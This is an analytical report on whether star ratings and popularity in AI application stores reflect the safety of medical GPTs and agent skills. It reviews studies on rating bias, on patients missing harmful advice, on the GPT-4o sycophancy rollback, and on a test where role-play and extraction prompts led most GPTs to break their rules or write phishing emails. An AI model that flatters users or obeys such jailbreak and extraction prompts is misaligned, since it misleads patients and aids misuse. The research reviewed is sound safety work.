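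The weight should depend on how much applications' true average ratings differ. In the standard version of the method, it is the variance of individual ratings for one application divided by the variance of true averages across applications. If the standard deviation is 0.9 stars for individual ratings and 0.2 for true averages, the weight is 0.81 ÷ 0.04, or about 20. If true averages varied more, the weight would be smaller, and a handful of ratings would count for more.

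This adjustment would matter a lot for medical GPTs, since 231 of the 573 with a score had fewer than ten ratings. With the same store mean and weight, none of those 231 could score above 4.52, even with nine perfect ratings. An unrated GPT would get the store mean of 4.3. That is fairer than giving it zero stars, but it assumes that unrated GPTs are as good as the small minority with ratings, and there is little evidence for that.

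Weighted averages correct for chance, but not for differences between users who leave ratings and those who don't. In the earlier invented example, a GPT scored 4.5 although its users would have given it 3.4 on average, because most of the disappointed users left without rating it. With 400 ratings collected in the same way, the formula would lower the inflated score only to 4.49, because it adjusts scores less as the number of ratings grows.

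### When silence is informative: evidence from eBay

Silence can be very informative in a market where most people leave feedback. Basiri and Brunsdon again use burglary as an example. If 99 per cent of a city's residents report having had no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but the same report from 10 per cent of residents is much weaker evidence. eBay was once fairly close to the first case.

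*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006), a working paper that became a 2008 article in *Management Science*, studied 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins between April and September 2002, all of which ended in a sale. The data included any feedback left within 90 days. Buyers rated 67.8 per cent of the sales and sellers rated 77.5 per cent. Both stayed silent in only 11.8 per cent. Ninety-nine per cent of the buyers' ratings were positive, which would suggest a nearly perfect market to anyone who looked only at the feedback.

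Dellarocas and Wood wanted to know how satisfied the silent traders were, which one side's ratings alone cannot show. If 1 per cent of sales get a negative rating, it could be that 1 per cent went badly and every victim reported it, or that 10 per cent went badly and a tenth of the victims reported it. The same problem arises in the silence model, because a count of complaints gives only the product of h, r and w.

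On eBay, the buyer and seller could each rate a sale positive, neutral or negative, or say nothing, which makes 16 possible combinations. Dellarocas and Wood assumed that traders either rated honestly or stayed silent. The chance that both leave positive ratings is then the chance that both are satisfied, multiplied by the rates at which satisfied buyers and satisfied sellers leave ratings. Similar equations cover the other 15 combinations, and all 16 together contain 15 unknowns, few enough to estimate. Dellarocas and Wood also prove that without some such assumption about how people report, the problem has no unique solution, however many kinds of rating a site offers.

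Their most detailed model also used the order and timing of ratings, because traders often returned a favour or held back for fear of retaliation. It estimated that buyers were satisfied with 78.9 per cent of sales, mildly dissatisfied with 20.4 per cent and very dissatisfied with 0.7 per cent. Before the seller had rated them, satisfied buyers had a 68 per cent chance of leaving feedback, and mildly dissatisfied buyers had less than a 3 per cent chance. Very dissatisfied buyers left feedback about 79 per cent of the time, but there were so few of them that the true figure could be anywhere from 52 to 97 per cent.

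So silent buyers on eBay were often dissatisfied. In the simpler model, which ignores timing, 18.5 per cent of all buyers were dissatisfied to some degree, and its estimates imply that about 55 per cent of silent buyers were. Silence was therefore evidence against a seller, and Dellarocas and Wood argued that eBay should publish the number of sales for which each trader had received no feedback.

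One simple way to use that number is to divide a seller's positive ratings by their total sales instead of their total ratings, so that every silent buyer lowers the score. In the coin auctions, this would lower the overall figure from 99 per cent to 67.

Biased ratings can also be useful without such correction. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) built a model of how buyers learn about sellers and fitted it to eBay's records and a survey. In their model, buyers are more likely to leave feedback when a transaction teaches them something about the seller. After 25 transactions, the ratings were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. If the same were true of medical GPTs, a few dozen conversations would be enough to judge one.

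### What AI application stores lack

The most obvious difference is that GPTs get far less feedback. Coin buyers on eBay rated about two sales in three, while the sampled GPTs had one rating for every 151 conversations, roughly a hundredth of the rate. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because regular users have many conversations with a GPT but can rate it only once. Still, even if one user in 30 left a rating, that would be far below eBay's rate. When so few users leave ratings, a missing rating is almost no evidence of whether a user was satisfied. Dividing positive ratings by conversations would mainly measure how often each GPT's users return and how inclined they are to leave ratings.

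Visitors also cannot see how many users stayed silent. Each eBay sale has one buyer, and Dellarocas and Wood could count every sale. The GPT Store shows a rounded number of conversations, which could come from thousands of patients or from a few enthusiasts and the builder's own testing. OpenAI presumably has the exact figures and could include silent users in a GPT's score. Dellarocas and Wood's method would be harder to apply, because it relies on both sides rating the same transaction, and builders do not rate their users.

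Buyers on eBay also usually knew when something had gone wrong. Of the 191 negative ratings that coin buyers left, 76 were about coins that never arrived and 66 were about the quality of those that did. A buyer may miss a skilful forgery but will notice if a coin doesn't arrive. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a drug may not notice, because it may look just as good as a correct one.

Finally, the eBay studies are about ordinary quality, which shows up in many transactions, whereas a serious hazard may show up in very few. A GPT that gives a harmful answer in 2 per cent of conversations has a 60 per cent chance of giving none in its first 25. Even if every user were an expert who reported every error, there would usually be no harmful answer to report in those 25 conversations.

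Dellarocas and Wood suggested using their method to rate physicians, provided that whoever ran the system had records of every visit, rated or not. They thought insurance companies might have such records. For AI applications, the company that runs the store is in the best position to keep equivalent records. But the method would estimate how many people were satisfied, and that would include someone who took a dangerous combination of drugs on a GPT's advice and happened to feel better.

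## Whether users can recognise a dangerous answer

How well people can judge a product depends partly on its type. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which people can judge before they buy, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. A desk is mostly a search good, because a buyer can measure it in the shop, while a tin of tuna is an experience good. Three years later, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers cannot judge well even after using them. One of their examples was appendix removal. A patient recovers in much the same way whether or not the appendix was diseased, so recovery does not show whether the operation was necessary.

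Ratings suit experience goods, whose quality people can judge after using them. If a GPT recommends a hiking trail that closed two years ago, the hiker finds out on arrival and can give the GPT one star. Medical advice is largely a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after use, so a patient's rating of it may have little to do with whether it was right.

### Why outcomes teach patients so little

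The results of medical advice often come long after the patient has left a rating. Someone who follows a GPT's advice to ignore a changing mole may feel well for a year. When a result comes, it usually has several possible causes. Most back pain improves whatever the patient does. If the man on warfarin has a bleed, he may blame a fall instead of the ibuprofen. Patients also seldom learn what better advice would have achieved. A woman whose infection clears in ten days cannot tell that a different drug would have cleared it in three.

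Even a severe injury can be hard to trace to a chatbot. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. He followed its advice and replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and he had no obvious reason to rate the answer badly until he fell ill. He was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. His doctors heard about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to explain what he had done. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what the chatbot had told him.

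Less dramatic harms are easier to miss. DeVerna and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that wrongly reassures a user about symptoms. If a doctor diagnoses the illness months later, the user may never connect the delay with that conversation.

Patients could catch a bad answer while reading it, but most lack the knowledge to do so. A careful reader can notice when an answer contradicts the leaflet in a medicine box, but an omission gives no such clue. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction, so the patient does not know to look for it elsewhere.

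An answer can make a good impression on a user even when it leaves out something vital. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations* (2026), Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues had one copy of ChatGPT play a doctor and another play a patient or parent in four training scenarios. Three clinicians and three patient volunteers then assessed the conversations, and in 20 of their 24 assessments they agreed that the simulated doctor showed empathy. But in the scenario about a teenager who had harmed herself, the doctor never brought up drug use or sexual relationships, both essential topics in that kind of interview.

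### Patients' ratings of potentially harmful answers

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether patients' ratings reflect danger. The researchers took 100 questions from a German website where patients write to a panel of doctors, 20 from each of five specialties. In August 2023 they put each question to ChatGPT (GPT-4) and asked it to reply as a physician would. They then removed phrases that revealed whether a doctor or a chatbot had written an answer.

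Sixty-four patients, recruited at a hospital and partner practices, rated both sets of answers without knowing who had written them. They gave each answer one to five stars for empathy and one to five for whether it would have helped them. Each answer got about 20 patient ratings. Three physicians from the relevant specialty rated the same qualities and also judged whether each answer was correct or contained potentially harmful advice.

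At least one physician flagged 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers as potentially harmful. Patients rated those 16 no differently from the other 84 on either empathy or usefulness. Physicians gave the flagged answers lower average scores than the rest, with 3.93 against 4.59 for usefulness and 3.84 against 4.62 for correctness. Most of the flagged answers risked too much treatment, too little treatment or leaving the patient poorly informed. Spotting the problem could take specialist knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer.

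The three physicians rarely agreed on which answers were dangerous. Fifteen of the 16 flagged answers drew an objection from only one of them, and the other drew objections from two. It is unsurprising that patients missed dangers that most of the specialists also missed. The study's design also partly explains the drop in the physicians' scores, because whoever flagged an answer also helped to score it. With only 16 flagged answers, the study could have missed a small difference in the patients' ratings.

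Armbruster and colleagues conclude that patients cannot recognise these dangers on their own, but they did not ask the patients about harm. A patient who found an answer helpful might still have hesitated if asked whether it was safe. Their question, "would this have helped you?", is still the right one for judging star ratings, because it is close to what people consider when they rate a GPT.

Patients preferred the safer of the two sources. They rated ChatGPT 4.04 for usefulness and the website's doctors 2.98. The physicians objected to about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers on average, compared with 16.6 per cent of the doctors'. But the patients also rated ChatGPT higher for empathy, at 4.18 to the doctors' 2.7, and their scores did not separate ChatGPT's riskier answers from its safer ones. They may have preferred ChatGPT for its clear, friendly writing rather than its safety. That preference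 would be little help in choosing between two medical GPTs that run on the same model and write in much the same way.

The model in this study is more than three years old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. The finding about patients should hold for longer, because patients don't gain medical knowledge when models improve. Better models may even make the remaining errors harder to spot if the obvious ones disappear first.

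### Trust in inaccurate answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) found a similar pattern with an even older model. The researchers collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56 per cent as high accuracy and 44 per cent as low. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers drawn from a pool of 90, without knowing the source.

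| Participants' judgement | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants judged 87 per cent of the low-accuracy answers valid and were about as willing to follow them as the doctors' answers. The accurate AI answers scored slightly higher on every measure, so participants may have noticed some difference in accuracy. But the difference in trust was only 0.2 points, and chance variation could easily hide a difference that small when a GPT has only a handful of ratings.

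An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" after three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians who assigned the labels also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians judged the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The public's trust in the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been less misplaced than the paper's title suggests.

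### Choosing among a chatbot's suggestions

People use GPTs through conversation, which is harder to study than how they read a single answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom received descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to decide what care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

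Working alone from the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. When people used any of the three models, fewer than 34.5 per cent of their answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2 per cent chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

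The problem arose partly because users left out symptoms. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, so many users were shown a relevant condition and did not choose it. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. If every condition on those lists came from the chatbot, users kept about 68 per cent of its correct suggestions and 56 per cent of its incorrect ones, which is only slightly better than dropping suggestions at random.

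This makes the recognition rate in the silence model harder to interpret. These users rejected nearly half of the wrong suggestions, but also almost a third of the right ones. If users doubt good advice that often, their complaints will not reliably point to the dangerous GPTs.

In one pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Seeing both answers would have alarmed either user, but each saw only one.

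Some users steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one apparently held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. However, all the participants were working from a written description, and someone who is frightened or in pain might be less methodical. The models date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but newer tools still make serious errors. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health service, gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies.

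### Why repeated use does not solve the problem

Regular users might learn whether a GPT is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with students and questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with a GPT-4.5 assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others.

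In the third experiment, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each discussion, the assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time if it had been reliable before, and 21 per cent if it had been wrong on all four earlier questions. Among students who got no such feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

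The students also rated the assistant, which makes the study especially relevant to app stores. In the first experiment, with feedback, they rated their willingness to rely on it in real life at 4.1 out of 7 if it had been right in the first four discussions and 2.5 if it had been wrong. In the second, without feedback, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, again a gap that chance could explain. They did suspect the bad assistant of making more mistakes, but still put it only at the midpoint of the scale.

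Jones and colleagues told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, which is a harsher test than an ordinary GPT that gives a wrong answer unintentionally. They also did not let the students look anything up. Their no-feedback condition is still the closer match to medicine, where users are rarely shown the correct answer afterwards. If the GPT Store requires several uses before a rating, as builders reported, the extra conversations will not necessarily make patients better judges of safety.

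### How agreement and warmth raise approval

Patients who can't tell whether an answer is correct can still rate it by how pleasant it is, which rewards sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a man with chest pain writes that he is sure it's only indigestion. A GPT that agrees and suggests an antacid may please him more than one that tells him to call an ambulance, at least until he learns which answer was right.

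OpenAI ran into this problem in its own training in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that its changes had together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. In trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had thought its behaviour was slightly off. A builder who keeps rewriting a medical GPT's instructions to raise its star rating could make the same mistake on a smaller scale, without expert testers.

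Experiments suggest that a friendly manner can make errors more persuasive. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six hard general-knowledge questions with help from a warm or neutral chatbot, which gave wrong answers to half of the questions. People agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Participants could check the answers elsewhere, but whether they did depended mainly on their existing attitudes. Some checked everything, while others trusted the chatbot by default. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

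People can also prefer the less safe of two chatbots. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports a test with ASHAs, who are community health workers in India. They preferred a chatbot that presented itself as a friend and fellow health worker over one that wrote in the style of the health department, so a store that ranked the two by user approval would have put the friendly one first. But they tended to accept the friendly chatbot's mistakes uncritically, and they used the official-sounding one better. In clear-cut cases, they trusted 90.5 per cent of its correct advice and followed only 9.1 per cent of its incorrect advice. One worker explained that the official style had made her slow down and compare the advice with what she already knew.

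The timing of a rating may add to the effect. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports that earlier studies often found that talking to an AI briefly lifts people's mood. In its own study, people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. Someone who rates a GPT right after a comforting conversation may therefore rate it higher than they would later.

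### The appearance of expertise

The health workers had some knowledge to compare the official-sounding advice with. Wolfe and Hiniker (2024), in *Expertise Fog on the GPT Store*, worry about people who have none. They use "expertise fog" for a design that presents a source as an expert without showing that it has any expertise. When they searched the store for "medical" in February 2024, the second result was Medical GPT, a "friendly virtual doctor for broad medical advice". Others on the first page were named Medical Genius and Medical Mentor. OpenAI had set a precedent by giving its own GPTs names such as Math Mentor and Tech Support Advisor.

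A GPT presented as an expert may consist only of a paragraph of instructions that ChatGPT drafted for the builder. Wolfe and Hiniker point out that it takes a real expert to tell whether a GPT can stand in for one, but people turn to the GPT because they don't have an expert. Wolfe and Hiniker themselves could not tell whether the GPTs they tried gave sound legal, medical or financial advice, because they are not lawyers, doctors or financial experts.

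Their position paper is based on store listings and did not test how the titles affect users. The closest test is another experiment by Shekar and colleagues, who told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI help. The labels made little difference overall, although "doctor" raised trust in the accurate AI answers and not in the inaccurate ones. This effect is weaker than the concern about expertise fog would suggest, but a GPT that plays a doctor throughout a conversation may affect users differently from one line at the start of a survey.

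The writing itself may matter more than the title. In a separate experiment, Shekar and colleagues asked 98 people whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, and were just as confident when they were wrong. One of Bean and colleagues' participants justified a medical decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a useful clue with people who hesitate when they are unsure, but a chatbot can sound just as confident when it states a wrong dose.

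People also judge advice by whether it sounds sensible. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which 1,502 American adults' trust in health advice depended more on how intuitive it was than on its source. This puts a GPT at a disadvantage when the correct advice is surprising, such as that painkillers may be causing a person's frequent headaches.

### What users do notice

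Users are much better at noticing faults that take no medical knowledge to recognise, such as a GPT crashing, refusing to answer, being rude or asking for money. When a technical fault stopped two of the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study from replying, the researchers had to replace 98 participants. Some content errors are obvious too. One chatbot in that study, which took place in Britain, recommended calling part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency line.

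People also catch more mistakes in fields they know. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, each student's first discussion with the assistant was about a question the student felt sure of. In those discussions, the assistant changed students' minds 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. There was no such gap on the questions they were least sure of. So a pharmacist will probably catch more of a medical GPT's errors than a patient, though even professionals miss some. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians who assessed skin conditions with a model's help became more accurate overall but also relied on it when it was wrong.

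Low ratings will mostly be about the faults that users can easily notice. Suppose that, in 10,000 conversations, a medical GPT crashes or refuses to answer 300 times and gives dangerous advice 50 times. If users notice 90 per cent of the crashes and refusals but only 4 per cent of the dangerous answers, they notice 270 crashes and refusals and two dangerous answers. A builder could get rid of almost every complaint by stopping the crashes and refusals, and the 50 dangerous answers would remain. The number of dangerous answers might even rise, since some of the refusals were probably the safest response available.

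Users can also give a GPT a low rating for cautious advice. If it tells a woman to go to hospital and she turns out to have heartburn, she learns within hours that the trip was unnecessary and may well give it one star.

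## Whether ratings and popularity track safety in AI application stores

If patients can seldom recognise dangerous advice, the medical GPTs that give the most of it should be about as popular and well rated as the others. Ogundoyin and colleagues tested this in *Do No Harm?* by putting a clinical question to 1,500 of the medical GPTs they had collected and comparing the results with the store's popularity and user feedback figures. They concluded that these figures have almost nothing to do with accuracy. They may well be right, but their test could easily have missed a real connection.

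### One clinical question, asked five times

The researchers chose the 1,000 medical GPTs with the most conversations, 250 at random from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom. Because so few medical GPTs are widely used, the "top" tier ranges from GPTs with about 100 conversations to one with perhaps 4 million.

They took a patient case and diagnostic question from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and gave them to each GPT five times. They rated the answers with four automatic scores. The most important is G-Eval, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, for which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each answer on its consistency with the case, factual accuracy, completeness, citations and reasoning.

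Two other scores, BARTScore and cosine similarity, measure how closely an answer's wording and meaning match the text of the case and question. Neither compares the answer with the correct one, so an answer that discusses the patient's symptoms in detail but names the wrong disease could score well on both.

The fourth score, semantic entropy, is meant to measure how uncertain a GPT's answers are. Its formula requires the probability the model assigned to each word or part of a word. But the researchers say they used only the access ordinary users have, which excludes those probabilities, and they do not explain where the figures came from.

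Human reviewers checked the scoring for 300 of the GPTs and agreed with it in 90.5 to 94 per cent of cases. This supports the scoring, although the paper does not report whether the reviewers had medical training.

### Accuracy in the three tiers

| Result | Top 1,000 | Middle 250 | Bottom 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score below 0.8 | 25% | 22% | 30% |
| BARTScore of −3.5 or higher (better) | 42.1% | 30.0% | 24.8% |
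| Cosine similarity of 0.4 or higher (better) | 62.9% | 45.6% | 56.4% |
| Semantic entropy below 2 (better) | 79% | 33.3% | 10% |
| Suspected policy violation | 54.3% | 48.0% | 33.6% |

A quarter of the most-used medical GPTs scored below 0.8 for accuracy, so heavy use does not guarantee a good answer. It is less clear whether heavily used GPTs are more likely to give one. If the three usage tiers were equally accurate, differences at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in nine. But the results are also compatible with popular GPTs being more accurate. The true share of low scorers in the bottom tier could plausibly be anywhere from 1 percentage point lower than in the top tier to 11 points higher.

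The accuracy score is also an imperfect measure of safety. Five GPTs scored zero because they declined to answer, saying they could not give medical advice. Declining is much safer for a patient than a confident wrong diagnosis, but it receives the lowest possible score.

On the other three scores, the top tier did best. The gap in entropy between tiers is very large, but within the top tier the correlation between entropy and conversation count was only 0.006. It would be strange for popularity to predict a GPT's certainty so well between tiers and not at all among 1,000 GPTs whose use ranges from about 100 conversations to millions. The gap may exist because the researchers tested the tiers at different times, when the GPTs were running on different OpenAI models. The paper does not give the dates of the tests.

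### Why the correlations are close to zero

Ogundoyin and colleagues calculated their correlations within the top 1,000 GPTs, the only tier with enough reviews. The four scores' correlations with conversation counts ranged from −0.035 to 0.006, and their correlations with the numbers of positive and negative reviews ranged from −0.045 to 0.073. With 1,000 GPTs, chance alone often produces correlations up to about 0.06 in either direction. The researchers took these results to suggest that users "rarely recognize or penalize clinical errors".

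However, a single question is a very poor measure of how accurate a GPT is. A GPT that gets 95 per cent of clinical questions right may fail this one, and a GPT that gets 85 per cent right will probably pass it. Errors like these shrink a correlation by a predictable amount:

Expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in test results that comes from real differences between GPTs. (The formula assumes that popularity itself is measured perfectly.)

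Suppose that medical GPTs answer 92 per cent of clinical questions correctly on average, and that their true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance of true accuracy is then 0.05², or 0.0025, while the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.92 × 0.08, or 0.0736. Only 3.4 per cent of the variation in results comes from differences in accuracy between GPTs. If the true correlation between accuracy and popularity were 0.3, the correlation measured in a study like this one would average about 0.055, which is too small to distinguish from chance. With 50 different questions, it would average about 0.24, which would be easy to detect.

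Asking a GPT the same question five times shows whether it answers that question consistently, but doesn't measure its overall accuracy. A GPT that is weak on one disease may get the question wrong all five times and still be excellent on everything else. Asking more questions would have been practical, because the researchers could send about 100 prompts every three hours. At that rate, asking each of the 573 rated medical GPTs 50 different questions would have taken about five weeks.

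The GPTs may also have differed too little in accuracy for anyone to notice. They all run on OpenAI's models, and their average accuracy score was 0.92. If 1,000 GPTs gave equally good answers, accuracy and popularity would be uncorrelated even if every user were a doctor. A correlation near zero is not evidence that users miss errors unless some GPTs make considerably more errors than others, and one question is not enough to establish that.

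### How the study counted positive reviews

At least 427 of the top 1,000 GPTs had no visible rating, so there was no feedback to compare with their accuracy. The paper does not explain whether it excluded these GPTs from the correlations or counted them as having zero reviews.

It also doesn't explain how the researchers separated "positive" reviews from "negative" ones. They had no written reviews to classify, so they may have used each GPT's average rating to split its review count into positive and negative. Since almost every rated medical GPT averages at least 4 stars, the number of positive reviews would then be close to the total.

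A count of positive reviews is a poor measure of approval, however the researchers arrived at it. A GPT with 1,000 ratings and an average of 3.5 stars almost certainly has more positive reviews than one with 20 ratings and an average of 4.9. Finding out whether users penalise errors would require comparing accuracy with average ratings. The researchers say they analysed star ratings, but they don't report whether average ratings correlate with accuracy.

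It does report that conversation counts correlate at 0.9999 with positive reviews and 0.9656 with negative ones, and concludes that feedback reflects activity rather than accuracy. Some relationship is inevitable, because only people who use a GPT can rate it. But if these are Pearson correlations, which are calculated from raw numbers instead of ranks, a few very large GPTs could account for most of the relationship.

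A single GPT can create a strong correlation between conversations and ratings. Suppose the two are uncorrelated across 999 GPTs, with standard deviations of 20,000 conversations and 200 ratings. Adding one GPT with 4 million conversations and 100,000 ratings raises the correlation from 0 to about 0.99. As noted earlier, one medical GPT may have reached both figures.

The correlations are too close to zero to support the paper's further claim that less reliable GPTs often received more positive feedback. GPTs with worse scores for accuracy, similarity and entropy had very slightly more positive reviews, but also very slightly more negative ones. The largest of these correlations, 0.073, would account for only about 0.5 per cent of the variation.

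### Suspected policy violations

The gap between tiers is much clearer for suspected violations of OpenAI's policies, and here the popular GPTs did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions, and scored the risk that it broke the rules on health consultations, scams, privacy or illegal activity. A clustering algorithm then divided the scores into two groups at 0.45, and the researchers treated GPTs above that line as violators. They flagged 54.3 per cent of the top tier, 48.0 per cent of the middle and 33.6 per cent of the bottom. The difference between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. (The paper's text describes the top tier as slightly less risky, which contradicts these figures.)

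This may be because breaking the rules helps attract users. A name like "Instant Diagnosis AI", one of the paper's examples, appeals to people who want a diagnosis and also advertises a service that OpenAI's policies prohibit. A GPT that only explains medical terms breaks no rule but is less useful to them. Less popular GPTs may also have shorter listings, which give Gemini less text to flag. Missing or vague text was the main reason human reviewers disagreed with Gemini's assessments.

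These figures describe what the listings advertise, so they do not show that popular GPTs give more dangerous answers. A GPT that offers to interpret blood tests breaks the rules even if it interprets them very well. Most of the flagged GPTs had two or three violations, but the categories overlap. Under the researchers' criteria, offering personal medical advice without qualifications can count as a health consultation, a privacy infringement and an illicit activity.

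The figures for the human check on these results are also inconsistent. The paper reports that reviewers agreed with Gemini in 89.5 to 92 per cent of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can never be higher than the raw agreement, and at least one of the figures must be wrong.

The evidence on privacy is easier to verify. Of the medical GPTs, 170 could send data to outside services. Ogundoyin and colleagues note in their 2025 study that OpenAI requires such GPTs to declare a privacy policy before publication. But their 2026 study found that only 73 of the 170 had a policy that users could open. Some of the others had more than 25,000 conversations, so heavy use had not led anyone to fix a fault that users could find with one click.

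### Popularity and security in custom GPTs

In the 2025 study, Ogundoyin and colleagues tested 14,904 GPTs of all kinds with seven prompts to see whether popular ones are harder to manipulate. They used some prompts to try to extract a GPT's hidden instructions or persuade it to ignore its safety rules, and others to ask for help with crimes such as phishing, which uses fake messages to steal passwords.

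To measure popularity, the researchers combined five figures from the store. They wanted a ranking that would put quality ahead of quantity and be harder to manipulate than a conversation count. Their method automatically gives more weight to figures that vary more between GPTs:

| Figure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.328 |
| Total stars (average rating × number of ratings) | 0.273 |
| Number of ratings | 0.272 |
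| Average rating | 0.127 |
| Creation date | Almost 0 |

The formula then compares each GPT with two imaginary ones, one with the best value in the category for every figure and one with the worst. A GPT scores higher the closer it is to the best one and the further from the worst.

Despite the researchers' aim, 87 per cent of the weight goes to measures of quantity. Total stars and number of ratings also measure nearly the same thing, because most average ratings are similar. Even so, the formula can rank a little-used GPT highly. In the productivity category, a GPT with 300 conversations and only five ratings, all five-star, came 9th out of 769, just below one with 50,000 conversations and 558 ratings averaging 3.8.

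This happens because the formula counts an unrated GPT as having zero stars. Most GPTs are unrated, so a handful of good ratings can lift one far above the rest. The "top" tier in this study therefore includes some GPTs that hardly anyone used, and five of a builder's friends could put a new one there by rating it highly. The weighted average described earlier would have prevented this.

The researchers split each category by popularity into a top 35 per cent, a middle 30 per cent and a bottom 35 per cent, and concluded that less popular GPTs are generally more vulnerable. The differences between tiers look small. Depending on the test, the share of vulnerable GPTs ranged from 0.63 to 99.25 per cent in the top tier, 2.11 to 99.13 per cent in the middle and 1.87 to 98.19 per cent at the bottom, so it varied far more between tests than between tiers.

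On several tests, so many GPTs failed that popularity could make little difference. Role-play prompts led 96.5 per cent of the GPTs tested to break their rules, and 91.2 per cent wrote a phishing email. Only about 20 resisted all seven prompts, and most of those were not near the top of their categories. The GPTs date from November 2023 to January 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how newer ones would behave.

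User ratings are unlikely to reflect this kind of weakness. A patient asking about a rash does not try to extract the GPT's instructions or make it write a phishing email, so they never find out whether it would comply. The weakness mainly matters when someone sets out to misuse the GPT, and that person may be pleased that it complies.

In a smaller study, Rodriguez and colleagues checked whether GPTs complied with OpenAI's policies, which is closer to ordinary safety. According to Ogundoyin and colleagues, more than half of the 782 GPTs checked had violations, and there was no correlation between popularity and compliance.

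### Popularity and threats among agent skills

A malicious agent skill can act on the user's computer, for example by copying passwords, whereas a bad medical GPT can only give bad advice. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. An AI model read each skill's files, and the researchers ran nearly all the skills in an isolated environment. They then compared the share of skills showing signs of malicious intent across three popularity bands.

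| Marketplace and measure of popularity | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsMP (stars) | 5.8% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| ClawHub (downloads) | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

On SkillsMP, popularity made no clear difference to safety. The stars there are a running total, more like a count of bookmarks than a rating out of five. SkillsMP gathers its skills from GitHub, where people star whole repositories, so a skill's total can include stars meant for something else in the same repository.

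On ClawHub, the threat rate in the highest band was less than half that in the lowest. The percentages imply about 58 threats among 1,272 skills in the lowest band, 15 among 517 in the middle and 10 among 500 in the highest. A standard test for trend on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the series is not a trend, because neither step between neighbouring bands is large enough to rule out chance. But a steady fall with a clear difference between the two ends is what a modest trend looks like in a sample this size.

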